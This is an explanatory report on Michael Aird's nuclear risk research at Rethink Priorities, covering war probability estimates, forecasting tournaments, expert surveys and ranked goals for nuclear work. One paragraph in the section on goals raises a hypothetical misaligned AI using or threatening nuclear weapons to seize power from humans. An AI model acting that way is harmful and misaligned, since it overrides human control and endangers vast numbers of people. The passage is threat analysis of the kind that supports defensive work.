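# Michael Aird's nuclear risk research at Rethink Priorities and his move to AI governance

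## What the research was meant to decide

From late 2020 to late 2021, the researcher Michael Aird spent about half his working time studying the risks posed by nuclear weapons. He did this at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. He then moved to help manage the organisation's new team on AI governance, which is work on the policies, institutions and decisions that shape how people develop and use advanced AI. Much of his nuclear research came out only after this move, unfinished, on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where he writes as MichaelA.

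Around the time it hired Aird, Rethink Priorities had 16 staff. It had spent 72% of its working time in 2020 on animal welfare and 8% on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future deserve great weight (Rethink Priorities, 2020). Aird came to nuclear weapons as a generalist. He had a background in political and cognitive psychology and in teaching, and had done longtermist research at Convergence Analysis and the Center on Long-Term Risk.

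Rethink Priorities began its nuclear programme in 2019 to find out how far effective altruists, and longtermists in particular, should prioritise reducing nuclear risk, and which ways of reducing it are most effective. MichaelA (2021) restated these two questions in *Overview of Rethink Priorities' work on risks from nuclear weapons* after taking over the programme. Answering one does not settle the other. Even if nuclear war were likely and very destructive, it would be a poor target for funding if nobody had a workable way to make it less likely or less destructive. A cheap and effective measure might also deserve money when nuclear risk as a whole ranked below other problems.

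### How a nuclear war could damage the long-term future

Longtermists care about the deaths a nuclear war would cause, but they are more concerned about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. In *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk*, Aird, writing as MichaelA (2022), distinguishes between fairly direct and more indirect ways a nuclear war could lead to such a loss.

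The main direct path is through nuclear winter, a severe global cooling. Detonations start fires that produce black carbon, some of which rises high enough to stay in the atmosphere for years. The climate cools, harvests fail and famine follows. In his unfinished essay *9 mistakes to avoid when thinking about nuclear risk*, Aird (2021) says that the famine could plausibly kill billions of people after some nuclear conflicts. He adds that every step is disputed and under-researched, including how people would change their crops and whether international trade would continue. Even a famine on that scale would not by itself be an existential catastrophe. Something else would have to kill the survivors, or the world would have to settle permanently into worse values and political systems.

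The indirect paths do not require a nuclear winter, since a smaller war could change relations between the great powers, or provoke further conflict and riskier development of biological weapons or AI. Aird thought these possibilities deserved some weight, though he had not worked them out in detail. They also affect which wars one should try to prevent. Someone worried only about nuclear winter will care most about wars with many warheads, high yields and densely populated targets. But ten detonations on cities, or 400 on missile silos, could upset world politics without cooling the climate much, so anyone worried about political disruption has to take those seriously.

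The choice of targets therefore matters nearly as much as the number of weapons. Countervalue targeting means striking things an opponent values but that pose no military threat, such as cities and their populations. Counterforce targeting means striking military assets, such as missile silos and the sites from which a state commands its nuclear forces. Cities hold more people and flammable material, so the same number of detonations will typically kill far more people and put far more soot into the atmosphere under countervalue targeting. The two categories can overlap in practice. Aird points out that a capital city can be a counterforce target because leaders command nuclear forces from it.

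Aird later used this material in an August 2022 talk to students, which he posted as *Nuclear risk, its potential long-term impacts, & doing research on that* (MichaelA, 2023). He broke the nuclear winter path into steps and asked where someone could block it. He advised working both on preventing war and on limiting the damage if war came, so that one effort could fail without the other failing too. In a comment on the post, Matt Boyd objected that Aird had put the collapse of trade in a general category of other mechanisms, when it might be among the most significant effects of a nuclear war and could make the famine much worse. The objection seems fair, since Aird's own essay had already listed trade among the factors that affect the death toll.

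### Rodriguez's estimates

Luisa Rodriguez led the programme from 2019 until she left Rethink Priorities in early 2020. She ranked possible nuclear wars by the harm they might do and then focused on one between the United States and Russia. She examined whether each side's arsenal would survive a first strike, how many people the explosions would kill, how bad the famine would be, and finally how likely such a war was.

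Some of her results changed considerably after corrections. In her post on nuclear winter for Rethink Priorities, she first estimated that a US-Russia exchange would send 20 teragrams (20 million tonnes) of smoke into the atmosphere. She later raised this to 30 teragrams, with a 90% confidence interval from 14 to 66. This increased her estimate of the chance that such a war would cross her threshold for a severe nuclear winter, 50 teragrams, from just under 1% to about 11%. Her estimate of direct deaths depended on assumptions about targeting. Under more pessimistic assumptions than hers about countervalue strikes and escalation, Rethink Priorities put the expected toll at around 88 million.

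Rodriguez turned to likelihood in Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019). The simplest evidence was that states had used nuclear weapons in one war in 74 years, a rate of about 1.4% a year. She gave this number little weight, mainly because in 1945 only the United States had the weapons and nobody could retaliate. She also drew on Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, who had estimated the chance of an inadvertent US-Russia war from the frequency of accidents and false alarms. Their median was 0.9% a year, with an interval from 0.02% to 7%. Near misses are hard to interpret, because they may show either that the world has been lucky or that the checks work. Rodriguez noted that many of the false alarms had ended when officers found no other sign of an attack, but she called this very weak evidence of safety.

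The next estimates came from surveys of experts. Respondents to the 2005 Lugar survey gave a median chance of 10% for a nuclear attack within five years and 20% within ten. Respondents to a 2008 survey on global catastrophic risks estimated the chance of a nuclear war killing at least a million people by 2100, and their estimate works out to 0.39% a year. Only a 2015 survey of 50 national security experts asked specifically about Russia and the NATO states, and the result was 4.72% over 20 years. Comparing these answers requires converting them to yearly rates. If *p* is the chance over *n* years and every year is equally dangerous, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*). The Lugar figures become 2.09% and 2.21% a year, and the 4.72% becomes 0.24%.

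Her last source was a set of forecasts from Good Judgment Inc., a company that draws on forecasters with strong track records. The forecasters gave a 1% chance that a state would kill at least one person in a nuclear attack before 2021, or 0.40% a year. They gave a 3% chance that, if this happened, somebody would die in such an attack in Russia. Rodriguez used the product, about 0.01% a year, to approximate the chance of a US-Russia war.

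Rodriguez averaged across the evidence and estimated about a 1.1% chance of nuclear war each year, and a 0.38% chance of one between the United States and Russia. The second figure is the mean of 0.9%, 0.24% and 0.01%, and it depends heavily on the near-miss model, which contributes nearly four fifths of the total. Without that model, the average would be about 0.125%. The model's estimate for inadvertent war between the two countries is also more than twice the forecasters' estimate, although theirs covers a deadly nuclear attack by any state for any reason. Rodriguez warned that the figures were "deceptively precise".

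The 1.1% also mixes events of very different sizes. One input concerns an attack that kills a single person, and another concerns a war that kills a million. The figure is best read as the chance of some nuclear attack, and it is a poor guide to the chance of a war large enough to threaten the long-term future. As a rough illustration of that chance, multiplying Rodriguez's later figures of 0.38% a year for a US-Russia war and 11% for severe nuclear winter given that war yields about 0.04% a year, or one in 2,400. The same calculation with her earlier smoke estimate would have given less than a tenth as much.

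How serious these yearly rates look depends on the period considered. Matthew Rendall argued in another comment on Aird's talk that a war which is somewhat unlikely over a few decades becomes very likely if states keep their weapons for centuries. At a constant 1.1% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war within a century is about two in three, though nobody knows whether the rate would stay constant.

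### The plan of June 2021

The programme paused when Rodriguez left, and Aird resumed it at the end of 2020. At the time, Rethink Priorities described the task as finishing a project on the size of the risk and how much international treaties could reduce it. The task had grown by 10 June 2021, when Aird published his overview.

Aird divided the research into three strands. One dealt with uncertainties that affect many possible wars: how a conflict might start, how many warheads the combatants would use and against what targets, what would happen to the climate and crops, how many people would die for a given loss of harvest, and how new technology might change the risk. Another was to model wars between particular countries. He named the United States and Russia, then China and its potential adversaries (the United States, India or Russia), and "perhaps" India and Pakistan. The last was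 to survey and evaluate what people could do about the risk, including diplomacy, treaties, advocacy, technical assistance and further research.

The strands depend on one another. Modelling the death toll of a US-China war requires some idea of how many warheads would hit cities. Without that death toll, it is hard to compare a measure that makes the war less likely with one that helps people survive it. One person working half-time for a year was unlikely to finish all of this, even building on Rodriguez's posts.

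Aird also set out a theory of change, which explained how the research was meant to improve decisions by funders and their advisers; policymakers, policy advisers and advocates; other researchers; and people choosing careers or giving career advice. Most of the influence was to come through people with some connection to effective altruism. Rethink Priorities knew such people, and some of them could pass the findings on to politicians or officials they knew who had probably never heard of the movement. Aird also planned some direct contact with people outside the movement. As a side benefit, he expected Rethink Priorities to gain knowledge, connections and credibility that would help with later work on politics and security.

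Aird thought a small team of generalists could add to a field that governments and universities had studied for decades, partly by gathering existing knowledge and translating it for decision-makers. He also thought the team could ask questions the field tended to neglect, about long-term effects, priorities and explicit probabilities, and that it had no prior commitment to the importance of the issue or the value of a particular measure. His sketch, in the student talk, of three common outlooks among people who are not longtermists gives some idea of what he meant. An "alarmed advocate" looks at a graph of the world's warheads and points to the climb during the Cold War, while an "unconcerned skeptic" points to the long decline after it. A "competitive realist" points to the rise or resurgence of nuclear powers whose interests differ from those of the United States and its allies. Aird thought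 each outlook contained valuable points, and admitted that his labels might be uncharitable. But none of the three outlooks covers how nuclear risk compares with other problems, which was the programme's first question.

The weak part of the theory was that a Forum post had to pass through several people before it could affect a decision. Rethink Priorities (2021) interviewed actual and intended users of its research and concluded that it had helped about half of them improve at least one important decision. Those interviews covered all its subjects, however, and on nuclear security the organisation reported only that it had "engaged with relevant organizations and funders". By contrast, it credited its work on European farm animal policy with moving several million dollars.

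### What Aird published, and when

Little of the planned research became public while Aird was still working on it. He published the overview, and on 22 June 2021 Rethink Priorities and the prediction site Metaculus opened a forecasting tournament on nuclear risk. He announced a public presentation in *Event on Oct 9* (2021) and posted the recording as *Nuclear risk research, forecasting, and impact*.

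In 2022 and 2023 Aird was mostly editing and releasing material from 2021, with a great deal of help from Will Aldred, who worked on it in a personal capacity. This material included the post on high-level goals, which Aird drafted in about three hours in late 2021. It also included *Nuclear risk research ideas* (Aird and Aldred, 2022), which introduces a series of projects for other people to take up, and the later entries in that series, such as *Research project idea* (MichaelA, 2023). The two longest pieces are unfinished reviews that Aird began in 2021: *Technological developments that could increase risks from nuclear weapons* (Aird and Aldred, 2023) and Rethink Priorities' *Intermediate goals for reducing risks from nuclear weapons*, which covers aims narrower than "reduce nuclear risk" but broader than a single measure.

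| Date made public | Output | State |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2021 | Overview of the programme | Finished |
| 16 June 2021 | Announcement of the forecasting tournament | Finished |
| 9 October 2021 | Presentation on nuclear risk and forecasting (recording posted 21 October) | Finished |
| 29 March 2022 | *8 possible high-level goals* | Partial: a rough starting point from late 2021 |
| 8 April 2022 | *Nuclear risk research ideas*, introduction | Partial: mostly written in late 2021 |
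| August 2022 | Introductory talk to students (posted 10 April 2023) | Finished |
| 9 February 2023 | *Technological developments* | Partial: a shallow review |
| 15 April 2023 | *Research project idea*, on technological developments | Partial: drafted in late 2021 |
| 2023 | *Intermediate goals* | Partial: the first of four parts |
| No firm date | *9 mistakes to avoid* | Draft from 2021: the ninth mistake has only a heading and a note |
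| No firm date | Database of nuclear risk estimates | Draft |

Aird did some of the work planned in June 2021 on the general uncertainties and started the survey of interventions. But his list of shareable nuclear work included no model of a war between particular countries, so the programme still relied largely on Rodriguez's 2019 work for the US-Russia case.

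## Estimating how likely and how bad nuclear war would be

Rodriguez had to work with a few old surveys. Aird wanted forecasts on many more questions, so he turned to Metaculus, which combines its users' answers into a community forecast.

### The Metaculus tournament

Rethink Priorities (2021) launched the tournament with $2,500 in prizes and a plan for three rounds of questions. The questions covered how a war might start and escalate, what the combatants would target, how arsenals and technology might change, how bad the famine would be, and which interventions might help. Aird intended to use the forecasts in his own research and to send some of them straight to decision-makers.

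The tournament at first mixed questions about the next two years with questions about the next few decades, but the organisers later split it into three parts, according to Metaculus' *Nuclear Risk Tournament* (2021). The tournament itself kept the original prize money and the short-range questions, which closed by the end of 2023. The long-range questions moved to Metaculus' *Nuclear Risk Horizons Project* (2021), which holds 65 of them, mostly with answers due by 2030, 2035 or 2050. The third part was the Szilard Prize, $1,000 for essays that drew on at least three of the long-range forecasts. Metaculus' *Szilard Contest FAQ* names Aird as a judge, alongside Peter Scoblic of Harvard and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists. The organisers wanted essays because a probability alone may not give a decision-maker enough to act on.

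The tournament included short-range questions because forecasts about 2050 can't be scored until 2050. Once a question's answer is known, Metaculus scores everyone who forecast it and can then give more weight to people with good records. Short-range questions also test calibration, meaning whether events that forecasters call 10% likely happen about one time in ten. For the third round, in November 2021, TomL (2021) explained in *Announcing Round 3 of Nuclear Risk Tournament* that the site would hide the community's median forecast for roughly the first fifth of each question's life, which made it harder to score well by copying that median.

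After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Metaculus temporarily made the tournament private to review its security. RyanBeck later announced the top three forecasters, blednotik, MariaSh and jowo, in *Winners of the Nuclear Risk Tournament*. Aird had always planned to follow the tournament with a summary of the main results, but he wrote in an *Appendix* to his list of research ideas that "very annoyingly" he had run out of time. He expected that many decision-makers would lack the time or background to go through the questions and draw their own conclusions, so the missing summary was a serious loss for a project meant to inform them.

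The forecasts stayed online, but far fewer people forecast how bad a war would be than whether one would happen. By December 2024, 445 people had answered Metaculus' *Will a nuclear weapon be detonated as an act of war*. They put the chance by 2050 at 20%, with a range of 11% to 39%. Only 16 had answered Metaculus' *Will the total yield of nuclear weapons offensively detonated by 2050* by January 2025. They gave an 8% chance that the total would pass 1,000 megatons if any offensive detonation occurred. In *What fraction of nuclear weapon detonations by 2050*, MichaelA asked what fraction of detonations would hit well-populated areas. The median of 28 forecasters was 43%, but the quartiles were 1% and 88%, which suggests they were very uncertain.

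Another 17 people answered a Metaculus question about international trade, *If >100 offensive nuclear detonations occur by 2050*. They thought it 95% likely that, in that case, trade in goods would fall by at least a tenth for at least a year. That somewhat supports Matt Boyd's complaint that Aird had underrated trade, although a fall of a tenth is far from a collapse.

### A 25% chance by 2050

Aird's own headline figure appears in Rethink Priorities' review of intermediate goals, where he and Aldred put the chance of nuclear conflict by 2050 at around 25%. They started from a yearly chance of about 1%. The chance of getting through one year without a nuclear conflict is then 0.99, and the chance of getting through the 28 years from 2022 to 2050 is 0.99^28, or 75.5%. The chance of at least one conflict is what remains:

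1 − 0.99^28 = 24.5%

The footnote containing this sum mislabels the result as the chance that there will *not* be a single conflict. Read literally, the label implies a risk of about 75%, three times the intended figure.

They thought the yearly chance was quite likely between 0.3% and 3%. The same calculation with those values gives about 8% and 57%, so the 25% is the middle of a very wide range.

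The calculation assumes the same chance of nuclear conflict every year, because Aird and Aldred were very unsure whether the risk would rise, fall or stay level. The result depends mostly on the average annual risk over the period. Fourteen years at 0.5% followed by fourteen at 1.5%, for example, would give 24.6%, almost the same answer. To estimate the average, they relied on Rodriguez's evidence and five Metaculus questions. They thought these sources might underestimate the risk, because many concerned something narrower than "nuclear conflict". They had also written most of the review before the invasion of Ukraine.

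The later Metaculus forecast of 20% works out to about 0.9% a year, close to Aird's 1%. The agreement is weak confirmation because earlier Metaculus forecasts had influenced his figure.

### Why scale and targeting matter so much

Like Rodriguez's 1.1%, the 25% covers conflicts of very different sizes. Aird's draft *9 mistakes to avoid when thinking about nuclear risk* is mainly about the need to tell them apart. Aird thought "How likely is nuclear war, and how bad would it be?" was a bad question, and he wanted people to list the important scenarios and estimate the likelihood and harm of each.

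A nuclear war could involve a single detonation with no retaliation or, if arsenals grew, tens of thousands of detonations. Aird thought this difference alone could move the expected number of deaths from the thousands to the billions. Targeting widens the range further, since anywhere from none to all of the detonations could hit cities and other countervalue targets.

Aird's view of the risk of nuclear winter depended on how many weapons exploded over densely populated areas, which is the total number of detonations multiplied by the share that hit cities. He thought a nuclear winter was likely if that number was in the thousands and unlikely if it was under a hundred. He wished he had a clearer sense of the probabilities in between. In a war with 1,000 detonations, if 5% hit cities, that is 50 weapons, and on Aird's view a nuclear winter would be unlikely. If 60% hit cities, that is 600,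 which falls in the range where he was unsure.

He believed that a nuclear winter would probably kill at least hundreds of millions of people, and that a resulting existential catastrophe was plausible but unlikely. Milder cooling could also kill hundreds of millions, or perhaps billions, through famine, but was much less likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

Most of the other mistakes described in the draft come in opposite pairs. Some people assume that many more states will acquire nuclear weapons or that arsenals will grow a lot, while others never consider either possibility. Aird thought both unlikely in the coming decades, but put the chance above 1% and perhaps above 10%. Some people ignore nuclear war's effects on climate and food, while others overstate them. He also warned against denying that nuclear weapons have any benefits, such as deterrence, and against assuming that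 states which gave them up could never rebuild them.

In a section he had tentatively cut, Aird noted that a risk above zero makes war inevitable only "eventually", which could mean billions of years, and that the world might change long before then in ways that made nuclear weapons unimportant. This only partly answers Matthew Rendall's later argument, which was about the risk over centuries. But it is a good reason to trust the assumption of a constant yearly chance less over 200 years than over 28.

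### The database and the figure of 1.58%

Aird began collecting other people's estimates before he joined Rethink Priorities. In *Database of existential risk estimates*, MichaelA (2020) announced a public spreadsheet covering existential risks in general. He later drafted a separate one for nuclear risk and explained the idea in a set of slides, *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*. He thought people tended to rely on one or two well-known sources, or to combine numbers that measured different things, such as the chance that a state detonates a weapon and the chance that a war kills a million people. He proposed gathering all the estimates, converting them to a few common quantities (the yearly chance of any nuclear conflict, for example), and perhaps giving the better ones more weight.

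Aird acknowledged that many of the estimates were of low quality and that some had influenced others, so agreement between them could be misleading. He also suspected that people's decisions often didn't depend on the size of the risk.

A figure of 1.58% has since circulated under his name. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict important events, listed it as "Aird 2021" in a table of earlier forecasts. It is an extrapolated median estimate of how much nuclear risk contributes to total existential risk by 2100, so it is not the chance of a nuclear war or of extinction alone. Because it is an extrapolated median, it probably summarises estimates Aird had collected rather than giving his own forecast. The table also includes several estimates of extinction alone, and the institute noted that each forecast concerned a slightly different outcome.

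### Later forecasts by experts and superforecasters

The institute ran its own study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts in various fields and 89 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. Participants first made individual forecasts, then worked in teams, where they shared their reasons and tried to persuade one another before settling on final answers.

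The nuclear weapons experts and the superforecasters differed by a factor of two in their estimates of the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Their estimates for extinction differed by a factor of more than seven. The Forecasting Research Institute suggested that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war, and the teams' written arguments fit this. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would. Sceptics pointed out that many nuclear winter researchers had campaigned for arms control, though one team admitted it was hard to tell whether the research had led to the campaigning or the reverse. When estimating the chance of war, participants could not agree whether the base rate was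 zero, one or two events in 77 years.

In a later, larger survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) questioned 110 experts on nuclear weapons and 41 superforecasters in two rounds a month apart. The typical participant spent nine hours in total. The researchers asked about a smaller catastrophe, in which nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045.

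| Study | Outcome | Nuclear experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | One event kills more than 1,000 people by 2030 | 4.5% | 4% |
| 2022 tournament | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2050 | 3.4% | 1.83% |
| 2022 tournament | The same, by 2100 | 8% | 4% |
| 2022 tournament | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors, by 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% |
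| 2024 survey | At least 10 million deaths, before 2045 | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' answers do not fit together well. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so the event in the 2022 tournament is far more extreme than the one in the 2024 survey and should be much less likely. Yet the 2022 group gave it a 1.83% chance by 2050, and the 2024 group gave the milder event a 1% chance by 2045. The five extra years cannot explain this. Different people took part, and the 2022 group was forecasting in the first months of the war in Ukraine, but the mismatch is still a reason not to read much into a difference of one or two percentage points.

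It is also unclear whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 questions from the institute's 2022 tournament that could by then be answered. The two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably. But people who had done well on the short-range questions were no more likely to hold any particular view of the long-range risks, which weakens one of the reasons for including short-range questions in Aird's tournament. A good record on such questions may still identify careful forecasters, but so far it has given little help in deciding whose forecast for 2100 to trust.

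*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examined the risk in particular crises. Thirty-six experts attended workshops on conflicts between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. They read scenarios set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths, and estimated the chance that the crisis would cross each of a series of thresholds, from 100 more deaths up to nuclear strikes on a US state. Their estimates varied enormously, which the researchers attributed mostly to real disagreement about how escalation works and less to faults in forecasting as a method. The researchers also cited a case from March 2022, when eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, and the highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

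Participants largely agreed that a country would most likely cross the nuclear threshold with a test or demonstration, so some events counted as "nuclear use" in such forecasts might kill nobody.

### What the experts thought policy could do

Williams and colleagues also asked how much particular events and policies would change the risk. The median respondent thought violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple it. The median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had a 25% chance of happening by 2030 and would roughly double the risk.

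Two of six policies were clear favourites. The median expert thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 25%, and that a review by each of these states of its own safeguards against accidental or inadvertent use would reduce it by 20%. The superforecasters expected reductions of 15% and 10% respectively. The median expert thought that all six policies together would halve the risk. According to a later article from the same survey, presented at the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* seminar, respondents attached less importance to two much-discussed ideas, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first and an end to the US president's sole authority to launch them.

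These answers allow a rough estimate of what funding could achieve, which was part of what Rethink Priorities had set out to learn. The experts gave the communications network a 15% chance of being established, or 25% if somebody spent $500 million on it. The money would thus add ten percentage points to the chance of having a network that would cut a 5% risk of catastrophe by a quarter, lowering the overall risk by 0.125 percentage points. If a catastrophe killed exactly 10 million people, the spending would prevent 12,500 deaths on average, at $40,000 each. The superforecasters' medians (a 10% chance of the network rising to 18%, a 15% reduction in risk, and a 1% risk of catastrophe) give about $420,000 each. Multiplying medians like this is crude, and an actual catastrophe could kill far more than 10 million people. Still, a funder's estimate of the cost per death prevented would differ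 about tenfold depending on which group it believed. The survey also had few participants from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the most likely wars would begin.

### Grilo's much lower estimate

Vasco Grilo, a contractor for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters writing in a personal capacity, thought all the extinction forecasts were far too high. In *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* (2024), he put the yearly chance that nuclear war causes human extinction at 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about one in 170 billion. The superforecasters' median in 2022 implied a yearly risk about 600,000 times as high.

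Although Grilo disagreed with Aird, their estimates of the chance of war were similar. Grilo took 1.31% a year from Metaculus, slightly more than Aird's 1%. He then estimated a 4.22% chance that a war would leave the world without enough food, and a one-in-a-million chance that such a shortage would cause extinction. Multiplying the three gives an annual extinction risk of 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰. Finally, he took the geometric mean of this and 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, a lower figure he had derived from the death tolls of past wars.

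The 4.22% came from a simulation, and its inputs show where the uncertainty about nuclear winter lies. Metaculus forecasters thought that if a nuclear detonation killed anyone before 2050, there was a 39% chance of more than 100 offensive detonations and an 11% chance of more than 1,000. Combined with Aird's 25%, the 11% implies a less than 3% chance of a war with over 1,000 detonations by 2050. Most of the wars covered by Aird's 25% would then be too small for him to expect a nuclear winter. Grilo used results from two rival research groups for how much soot reaches the stratosphere per kiloton exploded over a city, and one value was 68 times the other.

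The weakest step is the one-in-a-million figure, which Grilo based on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* objected that this is the risk for a species in ordinary times, while the calculation should use the risk for a species short of food. The commenter noted that, by the same logic, nuclear war would add nothing to the risk of extinction. Grilo replied that humans are normally much safer than other mammals, and that a food shortage would put them in roughly the position of a typical species. This is possible, but he offered little evidence for it, and the whole estimate is proportional to this number.

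Another commenter thought that any probability so small was overconfident for something as hard to model as nuclear war. If there is even a 10% chance that the true risk exceeds 0.001%, one's overall estimate must be at least 0.0001%, however low the risk is otherwise. Grilo accepted the principle but expected his estimate to stay extremely low. The commenter's argument seems stronger. Grilo combined his two figures with a geometric mean, which pulls the result strongly towards the lower one. An ordinary average would have been 47 times as high but still far below the forecasters' numbers, so most of the gap depends on how much weight one gives to dangers that no model includes.

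In a further reply, a commenter agreed that nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction directly, but argued that considering only direct extinction "misses most of the existential risk". A war that wrecked the NATO countries could leave a dictatorship in control of the most powerful AI, or lead states to release biological weapons. Aird had also given some weight to such indirect paths. Grilo agreed that they were relevant, but doubted that preventing nuclear war was the best way to deal with them. He argued that someone worried about permanent dictatorship would probably do better to work on that problem directly.

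## Comparing reasons and goals for nuclear risk work

Whether to follow Grilo's advice depends on what someone hopes to achieve by working on nuclear risk. Aird thought many people in effective altruism were unsure of their aim, or had settled on one without considering others. In his March 2022 post on high-level goals, he listed eight possible aims in three groups and ranked them.

### Eight possible goals

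| Group | Goal | Aird's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist, focused on nuclear risk | Block fairly direct paths from nuclear war to lasting harm, such as nuclear winter | 1 |
| | Block more indirect paths, such as a breakdown in relations between great powers | 1 |
| Longtermist, focused on other problems | Career capital: give individuals skills, credibility and contacts for later work | 2 |
| | Movement strengthening: give effective altruism as a whole the same assets | 2 |
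| | Translatable knowledge: learn things that apply directly to AI or biological risks | 3 |
| | Movement growth: attract and keep members | 3 |
| | Epistemic hygiene: correct mistakes in the movement's own thinking | 5 |
| "Neartermist" | Reduce harm to people alive now or soon | 4 |

Aird called his view "pretty unstable" and thought every goal deserved some weight. Five of the eight goals are about benefits to other causes, and two people had told him their organisations saw such benefits as a major argument for nuclear work. For example, someone who knew nuclear policy well might introduce a colleague to a senior national security adviser, or lend credibility to a proposal on AI. Aird was warier of using nuclear work to attract large numbers of new members, because they might see it as a bait and switch.

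He ranked the neartermist goal low because he gave neartermism little weight, and he hadn't tried to work out how nuclear risk compares with other problems from that perspective. Neartermism also favours different priorities within the field. To someone who counts only deaths in the near future, a war that kills a billion people is about ten times as bad as one that kills 100 million. A longtermist may consider the difference much larger, because the bigger war is more likely to do permanent damage, and so may spend more on preventing very unlikely but extreme wars.

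The choice of goal can also determine whether a funder makes a particular grant. Suppose a historian wants to study the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put atomic energy under international control. A funder whose only aim is to prevent nuclear winter would probably decline. A funder looking for lessons about governing AI might accept. In that case, Aird thought the historian should write the study with that purpose in mind, and that the funder might count the money as spending on AI.

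Aird also mentioned an unusual direct path to disaster, which he had "hardly thought about". A misaligned AI, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, might use nuclear weapons, or threaten to, to take power from humans. Persuading political leaders not to attack cities would do almost nothing about this, though changing the size and structure of nuclear forces might make such an attack harder. But an AI could also use biological weapons or hacking. Aird therefore thought people should address this risk mostly through work on AI itself, such as technical research to prevent misalignment, with some nuclear work as an extra layer of defence once the movement had more resources.

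### Nuclear research as training for AI governance

Will Aldred made a detailed case for the career capital goal in spring 2022, while coordinating the nuclear risk programme of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), which ran a summer fellowship for new researchers. Aldred wanted more good researchers in AI governance but saw that beginners struggled to get in. He quoted the careers organisation 80,000 Hours as saying it was very hard to enter the field as a researcher without quickly becoming one of roughly the top 30 people in it.

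He thought nuclear risk work could help some of these beginners avoid the problem. The existential risk community had only the equivalent of about 12 full-time people working on it, about two thirds of them at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), so a newcomer could still find useful questions that nobody had tackled. Over a summer, a fellow would practise research, find out whether it suited them, and produce something to show a future employer. They would also learn about geopolitics and policymaking, which matter in AI governance too.

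Aldred also listed drawbacks. Fellows would not gain the knowledge or contacts best suited to AI governance, although CERI planned to let them attend an AI governance seminar programme alongside their nuclear work. For the claim about credibility, he relied on one unnamed person who knew the Washington policy scene. This person said it was relatively easy to reach the forefront of nuclear risk work, and that policy circles found the overlap between nuclear weapons and AI more credible than concerns about misaligned AI. At least one fellow, Peter Rautenbach, chose a project in that overlap. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, he studied how flaws in machine learning could increase the risk of nuclear use if states built it into their command systems.

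The weak point in Aldred's argument is his assumption that a fellow would otherwise take a summer internship unrelated to existential risk and read about AI governance in their spare time. Nuclear research may well be better preparation than that, but this does not show that it is better than work on cybersecurity, emerging technology policy, international relations or the less dramatic problems of present-day AI, all of which Aird had suggested as alternatives. Aldred acknowledged in a footnote that nuclear risk might not be the best field for such preparation.

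Aird worried that people already interested in nuclear risk would overestimate the value of nuclear risk work as training, and even more that they would not look at the alternatives. Aldred said he had considered whether motivated reasoning explained his own view and concluded that it did not. Although Aird criticized the idea, it had come out of a conversation between the two of them.

In a comment on Aldred's post, Aird agreed that a nuclear project would be the best next step for some people who wanted to work in AI governance. But he pointed out that many other routes were more direct, some of them very open to people early in their careers, and guessed that many applicants should try for both. Applying is often quick, and it is hard to judge one's own suitability. This is good advice, and it also affects Aldred's comparison, because people who haven't applied for AI governance positions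 don't know that an unrelated internship is their real alternative.

### Intermediate goals

A reason for working on nuclear risk does not settle how many people or how much money to devote to it, or what they should be used for. Aldred quoted Aird's 90% confidence intervals for the right allocation a few years later, which ran from 2 to 1,000 full-time workers and from $200,000 to $100 million a year. Aird was fairly confident that the allocation at the time should be at least several times the lower figures, partly because more research would help to show how much the problem mattered. The 12 existing workers were six times the lower figure, so his estimate was compatible both with keeping the field as it was and with greatly expanding it.

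The question of what to spend it on was the subject of Rethink Priorities' review of intermediate goals, which Aird and Aldred planned to divide into four categories:

- making nuclear conflict, or any other detonation that isn't a test, less likely
- changing how a nuclear conflict plays out, so that it does less harm
- helping societies withstand the harm or recover from it
- cross-cutting and indirect work, such as building up the field

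For most goals, they asked how progress would affect nuclear risk, how easily extra resources would produce that progress, which resources were most needed, and what side effects to expect. Their answers were rough guesses.

| Goal | Effect of progress on nuclear risk | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Complete nuclear disarmament | Major reduction | Almost impossible unless the world changes radically |
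| Less proliferation | Moderate reduction | Hard |
| Hotlines between all nuclear powers | Moderate reduction | Moderately hard |
| Fewer or smaller increases in existing arsenals | Moderate or major reduction? | Moderately hard? |
| Fewer nuclear accidents | Major reduction | Moderately hard |
| Lower odds that accidents or terrorism lead to nuclear attacks by states | Small reduction | Moderately hard |

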